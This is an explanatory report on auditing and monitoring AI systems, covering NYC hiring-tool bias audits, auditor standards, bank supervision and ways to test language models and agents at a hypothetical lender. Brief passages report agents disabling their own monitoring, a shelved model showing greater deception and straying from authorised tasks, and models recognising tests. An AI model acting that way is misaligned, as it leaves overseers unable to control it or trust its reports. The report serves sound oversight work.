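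If a tool produces scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 15 men and five women, the interview rate is 0.05 for women and 0.15 for men, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

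Missing data adds more uncertainty. Suppose another 100 people applied for the first job without stating their sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women would be 172/500, or 34%, and the ratio would fall from 0.86 to 0.69. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this calculation for the 116 bias audits they could find. In the worst case, where all the missing applicants belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, and when they assumed the same mix as among the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

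Some audits had little to do with the employer. The city's rules let employers pool data from other companies that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of an employer's own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and in at least one case they generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

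### Why so few employers published an audit

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

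The published results probably make the tools look fairer than they are. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8, but auditors told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer has good reason not to publish, because the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

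Gerchick and colleagues report a less favorable figure, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the reports that Wright and colleagues collected had about 30 ratios each, and an audit counts toward the 53% if even one ratio is low.

The law has had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York City.

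### The audit of the enforcement

In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025, and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main results. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its 311 hotline went to the wrong place. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

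In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, explain that the 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city was therefore checking employers that had published something, so it could not find any that had wrongly published nothing. They also report that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

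The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because most complaints had not reached the responding agency. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and promised to track complaints, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, look for violations without waiting for complaints, or commit to fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

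Enforcement may become stricter. A November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division at the agency, and lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities.

### Who pays the auditor

Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or in the outcome of the audit. But the employer chooses and pays them, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Wright and colleagues cite studies of pollution monitoring that found false data from companies and from the auditors they hired.

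There is no comparable proof for hiring tools, but one pattern in the published audits is suspicious. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point. This doesn't prove leniency, because clients with bad results may have kept them private.

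Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public repository run by the enforcement agency, which would stop them from quietly replacing old reports. Employers could still withhold bad results unless the auditor filed the report directly. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fee.

### Standards for AI auditors

Standards now set requirements for some auditors too. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes by which organisations govern their AI. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including the competence to assess organisations that develop or use AI (ISO, 2025). *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (BSI, 2025) explains that the auditors need specific competence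 criteria because the certification market is new.

A third layer checks the certifiers. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, was developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers in September 2025.

Such an audit examines an organisation's controls. A certifier could confirm that a lender reviews its models and follows up on faults without recalculating any of the scores behind its refusals. An applicant could learn something from the certificate about how the lender is run, but not whether her own score was right.

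The UK government wants to improve third-party auditing. Its technology department, DSIT, published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. The roadmap acknowledges that assurance providers struggle to find skilled people and to keep up with AI's capabilities. It considers three ways to raise quality, which *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, a blog post by wildandempty, summarises as credentials for individual auditors, certification of their methods and accreditation of their firms. Credentials would help a client identify a competent auditor but would not give that auditor access to the code.

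By June 2026, a consortium was dividing up the work. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, the computing society BCS leads on building a profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement. techUK also reports that investors have begun to require assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage. This demand matters because the roadmap does not propose any product regulation, as wildandempty points out.

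## What changes when the system is a language model or an agent?

The lender's default model turns four inputs into one number, and twelve months later the lender can check that number against whether the borrower defaulted. A language model produces text, and most of that text has no later outcome to check it against. An agent also takes actions, such as opening an account or changing a payment date, and each step depends on the one before. Both still need testing, monitoring, guardrails and audit, but the lender has to measure different things.

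Suppose the lender uses a language model to draft letters, then adds an assistant that answers borrowers' questions from the lender's policy documents. A few months later, the lender lets the assistant change payment dates, which makes it an agent.

### Why the earlier methods stop working

AUC and calibration compare each prediction with a single recorded outcome. When a language model drafts loan refusal letters, two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common, so the lender learns little by comparing a draft with a sample letter. It needs criteria instead, such as whether the letter gives the main reason for the refusal and whether every figure matches the applicant's file. Ordinary software can check the figures, but whether a borrower would understand the letter is a matter of judgement, and careful readers may disagree.

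The same input can also produce different outputs. A language model calculates probabilities for the next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one partly at random. If the assistant gets a particular question wrong one time in ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. Twenty repeats have an 88% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

Repeating questions can't replace asking a wide range of them, though. Suppose the lender asks 100 questions ten times each, and the correlation between errors on the same question is 0.5. The correction used earlier for payslips from one employer divides the 1,000 answers by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 180 independent cases.

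Borrowers can type anything into the assistant, so the lender has no fixed population to test it on. The lender can sort questions by topic and monitor the mix. If financial hardship rises from 5% to 15% of questions, the population stability index for hardship against everything else is 0.12, high enough to investigate under the usual cut-offs. But the index would miss a new kind of question within that topic, such as whether a hardship plan affects a mortgage application at another bank.

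Most organisations rent a language model from the company that built it, and that vendor may also update the model in ways that alter its answers without changing its name. The lender's validation then describes a model that is no longer in use. If the vendor offers dated versions, the lender can stay on one until it has tested the next. It should also run a fixed set of questions regularly to detect unannounced changes.

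Suppose the assistant answers 460 of 500 fixed questions correctly before an update and 445 afterwards. The individual answers are more informative than the totals. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, chance would almost never produce that result. If 35 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. In both cases, someone should read the answers that got worse, because they may all concern one policy. The lender should also run the set twice on the old version to learn how many answers change without any update.

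Small error rates compound when an agent takes many steps. If a task takes 12 steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 78% of the time (0.98¹²), assuming that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. In practice an agent may notice a failed step and try again, which raises the success rate but risks repeating an action that had already worked. For example, an agent may pay twice if it repeats a transfer because the first confirmation was slow.

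### Recording the whole trace

To monitor an agent, the lender records a trace, which is an ordered log of everything the system did in response to one request. The trace includes the prompt (the text given to the model, including the lender's standing instructions), the documents it retrieved, and its tool calls, which are its requests to other software. A shortened trace might look like this:

| Step | Record |
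|---|---|
| Request | Ana Silva asks to move her payment from the 1st to the 15th |
| Retrieval | Payment policy, June 2026 version: one free change a year |
| Tool call | Search for accounts under "A. Silva": two found |
| Tool call | Open the account of André Silva |
| Tool call | Open the account of Ana Silva: no changes this year |
| Tool call | Set her payment date to the 15th: confirmed |
| Reply | Tells her the new date |

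Suppose an agent answers a borrower's request correctly but opens a stranger's account along the way. A monitor that scored only the reply would miss this. Naveed and colleagues list other faults that may not show in the final response, including loops, unnecessary tool calls, invalid arguments and partly completed tasks. They describe monitoring how the agent reached its result as well as the result itself, with measures such as how many steps it took, whether its tool calls were valid and whether it kept to its assigned goal.

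Some of this is easier to check than free text. A tool call has a fixed format, so the lender can write exact rules for it: the account must belong to the customer who logged in, the agent may change a date only once per request, and no task may exceed 20 steps. The first rule would have blocked the call to André Silva's account. The lender can write such rules without deciding what a good answer looks like, but they work only for actions it thought to restrict.

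An auditor also needs the trace, because running the same request again may produce a different answer. The lender should store the actual text of each step. It should also record the versions of the instructions and documents, in addition to what it records for its other models. Traces contain personal data, so the lender must decide who can read them and when to delete them.

The agent should not be able to edit the log. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Separate software should therefore write the log, under permissions the agent doesn't have.

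### Separating retrieval errors from generation errors

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches the policy documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, then the language model writes an answer based on them. Naveed and colleagues point out that an organisation that scores only the answer can't tell whether it was wrong because the right passage was missing, the search returned irrelevant ones, or the model misused good evidence.

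Staff could check 200 answers and record, for each one, whether the search found the passage that settles the question and whether the answer was right.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search found the passage | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Search missed the passage | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 175 | 25 | 200 |

The search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has that passage. If engineers perfected the search and the model still got 95% right, 190 of the 200 answers would be correct. If they instead perfected the model's use of the passages it receives, 184 would be correct, so the search is the better place to start.

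Staff can test that conclusion by adding the missing passage to the prompt for each of the 16 wrong answers and rerunning the prompts. Any answer that is still wrong also has a generation problem.

The model probably got the four right answers without a passage by relying on general knowledge about loans that happened to match the lender's policy. If the policy changes, those answers will become wrong, and nothing in the documents will correct them.

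If the policy document is out of date, the search can find it and the model can summarise it faithfully, yet the answer can still mislead a borrower. Checking answers against the retrieved text shows whether they are faithful to it, but someone must also compare them with the policy now in force to establish whether they are correct.

### Using one language model to judge another

Staff rarely have time to read every letter, so many organisations give the job to a second language model, known as a judge. Its prompt contains the letter, the applicant's file and a criterion, such as "every stated reason appears in the file", and the judge returns a pass or a fail. A guardrail may use the same technique to hold back individual letters, but here the lender wants to know what share of all its letters are bad.

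The share that the judge flags is not the share that are bad, because the judge makes two kinds of mistakes. Its sensitivity is the proportion of bad letters that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of good letters that it passes. If p is the true share of bad letters, then:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the bad letters it catches, and the second is the good letters it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives:

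p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of letters, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95:

p = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

The true rate is 4%, half of what the judge reported. Of 10,000 letters, 400 are bad, and the judge flags 320 of them. It also flags 480 (5%) of the 9,600 good ones, making 800 flags in all. The correction gives the right number of bad letters but doesn't show which 320 of the 800 flagged letters are bad.

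Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and added a way to calculate the uncertainty that comes from both the human-checked sample and the test data.

That uncertainty can be very large when bad letters are rare. Suppose the lender estimated the specificity of 0.95 from 200 good letters, of which the judge wrongly flagged ten. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.98. The formula gives an error rate of zero at 0.92 and 7.7% at 0.98. With 2,000 good letters, the range for the error rate narrows to between 2.7% and 5.3%. The estimate of sensitivity adds further uncertainty, and measuring it requires known bad letters, which staff may have to write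 themselves. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the judge seem more sensitive than it is.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the vendor updates the drafting model and its mistakes become subtler, so the judge now catches only half of them. The true rate is still 4%, but the judge flags 0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 6.8% of letters. Using the old sensitivity, the lender would calculate a rate of 2.4% and conclude that the update had improved the letters. An update to the judge could cause the same mistake.

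The lender can guard against this by having staff check a random sample of current letters each month, as described earlier for misread payslips. These checks measure the judge's average error on the letters it is judging now. They take staff time, but the lender can also use them to see when its figures for sensitivity and specificity are out of date.

### How reliable judges have been in tests

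A judge's verdict can depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which it sees the answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better, then swapped the answers and asked again. It gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Judges in the study also tended to favour longer answers. An organisation can reduce the effect of order by running each comparison both ways, or avoid comparisons by asking narrow yes-or-no questions about one answer at a time.

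Later studies tested judges on narrower criteria. *HealthBench* (2025), by Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, compared a judge based on GPT-4.1 with physicians in assessing whether answers to health questions met particular criteria. The judge scored 0.71 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives about 0.5. The physicians often disagreed with one another too, and in five of the seven areas the judge matched their assessments better than the average physician did. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, used a judge to grade AI agents' attempts to reproduce machine-learning research. The judge achieved an F1 score of 0.83 against human grading.

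Judging an agent's whole trace appears to be harder. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model judges on 1,302 expert-reviewed traces of agents carrying out tasks on websites. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge labelled successful were failures. Fixed rules made the opposite mistake, missing nearly half of the real successes. If the lender used one of these judges to decide whether to give its agent more responsibility, the agent would look considerably better than it was.

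The judges in these studies are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes on the same material. But stronger models also write the letters and carry out the tasks, and their remaining errors may be harder to find. A judge from the same family as the model it assesses may miss the same kinds of errors that model makes. Published scores therefore can't replace figures the lender measures on its own letters.

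### A release stopped by testing

Developers also test language models before release, and the results can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included greater deception and difficulty keeping to authorised tasks.

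The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests had some influence on what it released, since shelving a planned product is expensive. In the language of model risk management, the reviewers had enough standing to get OpenAI to act on a result. The decision is weaker evidence about the models OpenAI does release, because one failure doesn't show how many faults the tests miss. OpenAI also wrote the standards and ran the tests itself.

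A pass is also harder to interpret than a fail because models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over to deployment.

A lender that rents a model benefits from the developer's tests but can't rely on them alone. OpenAI, for example, did not test whether loan refusal letters give the right reason or whether an agent opens the wrong customer's account.

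### The OCC's framework for examiners

In April 2026, American bank supervisors excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2. The OCC partly filled that gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin introduces a framework that examiners may use to review how banks use AI in ordinary business, including credit decisions, payments and customer service.

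The name "super intelligence" is misleading because a system does not have to outperform people at anything to qualify. Following a presidential order, the OCC uses the term for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Even the lender's four-input default model probably counts, although the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems and leaves other models to the April guidance.

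The framework has sixteen components, such as testing, privacy and vendor risk, grouped into six pillars. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | The agent may change payment dates but not interest rates |
| Risk | What follows if an output or action is not fit for purpose | A wrong date could cause a missed payment |
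| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | A rule blocks access to other customers' accounts |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | A named manager receives the monthly error estimate |
| Resilience | How the bank contains failures and keeps working | Staff can change dates by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Auditors examine a sample of traces |

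The OCC also gives an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers by their potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to the system and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The lender's assistant would therefore become riskier once it could change payment dates, even if the underlying language model stayed the same.

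Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists further factors that a bank could weigh, including whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers and which systems the agent has permission to use. Ranking models by portfolio size gave little weight to the lender's $500 emergency loans. The further factors let a bank count the harm to an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan and can't repair a car, at least where the bank uses generative or agentic AI.

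Counting human oversight as a reason for a lower tier is more questionable. A bank could add a reviewer who approves nearly everything and then classify the system as less risky, a danger Green warned of. The framework partly addresses this. Morrison Foerster explains that examiners distinguish human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person reviews an action before it takes effect, from human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a person monitors the system and has the "practical ability to intervene". An examiner who takes that phrase seriously would ask how many errors the reviewer has caught.

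Other parts of the framework suit language models fairly well. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank might adjust how often and how independently it validates a model based on how much the outputs vary and how often the vendor updates it. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For the lender, that would mean tracking every attempt to open the wrong account, even if 99.9% of requests went well.

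The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards, and banks don't have to treat this kind of AI as a separate category of risk. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks aren't expected to use the framework to assess themselves either. But existing law still applies, and a sensible bank will prepare for the questions its examiner may ask. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly. It also discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI, and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

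The request for information that the three federal agencies announced in April would cover model risk management generally as well as AI. It would gather evidence from banks and the public without imposing rules. The agencies promised it "in the near future" in their guidance, which FINOS's *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) quotes. It was still only a plan in May, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), and in June, according to The Daily Record (2026). There is no sign that the agencies had published it by early December.

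Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have been privately questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. A bank with complete traces could tell them how many times its agents exceeded their permissions.

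## How well do these controls work in practice?

Most of the monitoring tools that organisations can buy or download have no published test behind them. In their November 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found 78 that present a monitoring approach or tool, and sorted them by the evidence each one offers:

| Evidence | Sources |
|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 |
| Test on public data | 11 |
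| Test on private data | 11 |
| Controlled test with users | 2 |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 |

The count partly reflects where Naveed and colleagues looked. Of the 45 sources without an evaluation, 42 come from outside the academic literature, and many are vendors' websites. The review also leaves out methods that researchers had tested only on benchmarks, such as most of the drift detectors compared earlier. An untested tool may work well, but a buyer has no way to know. The problem is worst for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. One vendor reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but that does not show that the product catches faults.

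No source monitored all five layers that Naveed and colleagues distinguish: data preparation, the model itself, the steps an agent takes, the servers, and the application with its business results. Eight sources covered four layers, the most that any did. A conventional model has no agent, so only four layers apply to it, but most sources cover far fewer. At the lender, a tool that watched only the model would show a jump in refusals without showing that the income supplier had changed its format.

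Monitoring helps people only if a monitor detects a problem, someone repairs it, and the repair leads to better decisions or treatment. There is decent evidence that monitors detect changes. Evidence that alarms lead to repairs comes mostly from individual cases and interviews, and there is hardly any evidence that the repairs leave people better off.

### What monitors catch at large companies

LinkedIn has published unusually detailed results. *AlerTiger* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that had monitored most of the company's production models for over a year. Every day it calculates statistics, such as the average and the share of missing values, for each input and for the model's scores. A neural network uses the previous two to four weeks of data to predict each statistic, and a second stage estimates whether any deviation is a real anomaly. The system then e-mails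 the model's owners.

Xu and colleagues tested it on recorded data from more than 1,000 models. The data included 18 periods when a model's owners had noticed worrying behaviour or worked on a real fault. The table shows each method's precision (the share of alarms that were right) and recall (the share of the 18 periods it found).

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| AlerTiger with all its filters | 50% | 94% |
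| AlerTiger without filters | 47% | 100% |
| Prophet, a standard forecasting method | 44% | 100% |
| ARIMA, an older forecasting method | 45% | 94% |

Without filters, AlerTiger found all 18 periods and raised about 20 false alarms. The filters removed about three false alarms but made it miss one real problem. Prophet also found all 18, with about 23 false alarms, so the neural network is only slightly more accurate. Its main advantage is speed, since it took 35 minutes and Prophet took 14 hours.

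An engineer who gets one real fault for every two alarms has good reason to keep reading them. But the recall figures are probably too high, because the 18 periods include only problems that somebody noticed, so a fault that both the owners and the monitor missed would not be counted. Naveed and colleagues list AlerTiger among the live evaluations, but these figures come from replaying old data.

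One of the filters ignores any change that lasts less than two days. That may suit a site that recommends jobs and posts, but at the lender a one-day fault could affect 330 applicants.

The evidence from live use comes from two cases. In one, LinkedIn redesigned part of its interface, which changed how it recorded members' activity and disrupted nine of a model's inputs. AlerTiger alerted the owners, who retrained the model. In the other, several of a new model's most important inputs had the same value for every member because the live system was filling in defaults. The team stopped the rollout until it had fixed the fault. Xu and colleagues report business gains from both repairs but don't give figures or say how many other alerts led to a repair.

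Other live evaluations measure different things. *Health Assurance* (2023), which describes LinkedIn's wider monitoring platform, reports an average precision of 60% across more than 250 models but gives no recall in its summary. Naveed and colleagues count Data Sentinel, a LinkedIn system that checks data against rules written by engineers, among the few systems with reported business results. They note that such measures vary from source to source, which makes them hard to compare.

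*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, describes Anthropic's tests of classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to defeat an early version, and none found a single technique that worked on most of the forbidden questions. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The test with real users measured only this drawback, so the evidence that the classifiers prevent misuse comes from staged attacks.

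### How quickly models get worse

Monitors have more to find when models deteriorate often. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues fitted four types of model to past data, using 32 data sets from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, and tested them on later data without retraining. Performance declined over time in 91% of cases. Some models worsened gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a model that is retrained once a year could fail between updates.

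The 91% is not a failure rate for deployed systems. It includes small declines, and many organisations retrain their models regularly.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues fitted seven kinds of model to admissions from 2003 at US veterans' hospitals, then tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but all increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have seen little wrong, even as more and more patients crossed a fixed threshold for treatment.

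### The Epic sepsis model

A model can also perform badly from its first day in a new place. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and patients need antibiotics quickly. Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

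Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At a score of 6, which the hospital used as its alert threshold, the results were:

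| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Many of the correct alerts were of little use because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to follow up about 38 alerts to find each of them.

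Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. But changing the alert threshold could not have raised the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

Timing probably explains part of the gap. A model can look accurate if it scores patients after a doctor has begun to suspect sepsis, because the record already contains the doctor's orders. In 2021 the health news site STAT reported that the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted scores recorded before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded scores recorded after clinicians had begun testing for or treating sepsis.

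The pandemic then changed the mix of patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). Around the time of the first COVID-19 cases, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The model may have been just as accurate as before, since sicker patients should produce more alerts. But staff had more alerts to handle, and Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020.

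In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic was overhauling its sepsis model. The company changed the inputs and the definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of the model with 598 patients in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital. For about half of them, the system alerted doctors and a pharmacist. Those patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the others, and over the next 28 days they spent more time alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The trial was small and limited to one department, and having a pharmacist respond to alerts may have helped a good deal. Even so, a model with a poor AUC in one hospital seems to have helped patients in another, so the AUC alone isn't enough to decide whether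 a hospital should use it.

### Which control should have caught the gap?

Testing before release should have revealed the problem. Wong and colleagues needed only the model's scores and the hospital's own records, so a hospital could have run the same test during shadow running. US bank supervisors had told banks since 2011 to check vendor models against the banks' own outcomes, and the same rule would have suited hospitals.

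A review of the model's design could have raised concerns even sooner. A validator who asked how Epic defined "sepsis" in its data, and whether the inputs included doctors' own orders, would have had reason to doubt the reported AUC. Hospitals could do such a review only if Epic disclosed enough about the model.

Drift monitoring, by contrast, would probably have missed the original problem. A hospital that used the model's first three months as reference data would have compared poor performance with equally poor performance and found no change. Monitoring would have detected the surge in alerts in 2020, but staff could see that without a statistical test.

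Local testing is now common but far from universal. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025). About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their health records system. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked them for bias. The survey covered whether hospitals had tested their models, but not how well they tested them or whether a bad result changed anything.

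There is even less research on monitoring medical AI after release. Naveed and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Andersen and colleagues that found little empirical evidence or practical guidance on monitoring the performance of clinical AI.

In one of the larger studies, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025), Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues used the records of more than 140,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicted which patients would die within two weeks. They tested for data drift without using information about which patients had died, and retrained the model whenever a test detected drift. Retraining improved the predictions during the pandemic. But they simulated all of this on past records, so the improved predictions did not affect any patient's treatment.

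### Why alarms often don't lead to repairs

Practitioners have more trouble with what happens after an alarm than with detection. Naveed and colleagues counted how many of their 94 sources report each difficulty, and how many offer something that addresses at least part of it:

| Difficulty | Sources reporting it | Sources addressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling drift from normal variation | 9 | 18 |
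| Poor alerts and badly set thresholds | 15 | 19 |
| Late or missing outcomes | 15 | 8 |
| Unclear ownership and missing skills | 30 | 10 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |

The most commonly reported difficulty is finding the root cause of a fault, which 31 sources mention but only a few address. Researchers and vendors have focused mostly on drift, perhaps because a drift test can run on any company's data. Deciding who should repair a broken feed, by contrast, depends on how the particular company works.

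A common complaint about monitoring is that it produces too many alerts. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024). One engineer ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. In separate work with Meta, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues say existing methods for checking training data are hard to use in practice because they raise too many false alarms, need manual tuning or can't handle the volume.

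Even a correct alert may have no obvious owner. If the lender's data team runs the income feed, its credit team owns the model and its engineers receive the alerts, each can reasonably assume another team is handling the problem. In the focus groups described earlier, Leest and colleagues found that practitioners had to match signals from different tools by hand and contact other teams to find a cause. They also rated monitoring as "advanced" in only one of the seven sessions and as "early" in four, a stage at which teams rarely act on what they track.

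In *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024), Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries and found that many models in use had no monitoring. Leest and colleagues cite another survey in which 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or ones they had built themselves.

Rao and colleagues heard similar complaints when they prepared NIST's March 2026 report, also known as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted monitoring into six categories. The examples here are invented:

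| Category | What it checks | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Defaults match predictions |
| Operational | Whether the service is reliable | Scores arrive within a second |
| Human factors | Whether people can understand and use it well | Loan officers can see why the model flagged a case |
| Security | Whether it resists attack and misuse | Nobody can alter a stored income |
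| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Refusal letters give the reasons the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it is good for people | Refused applicants don't turn to loan sharks |

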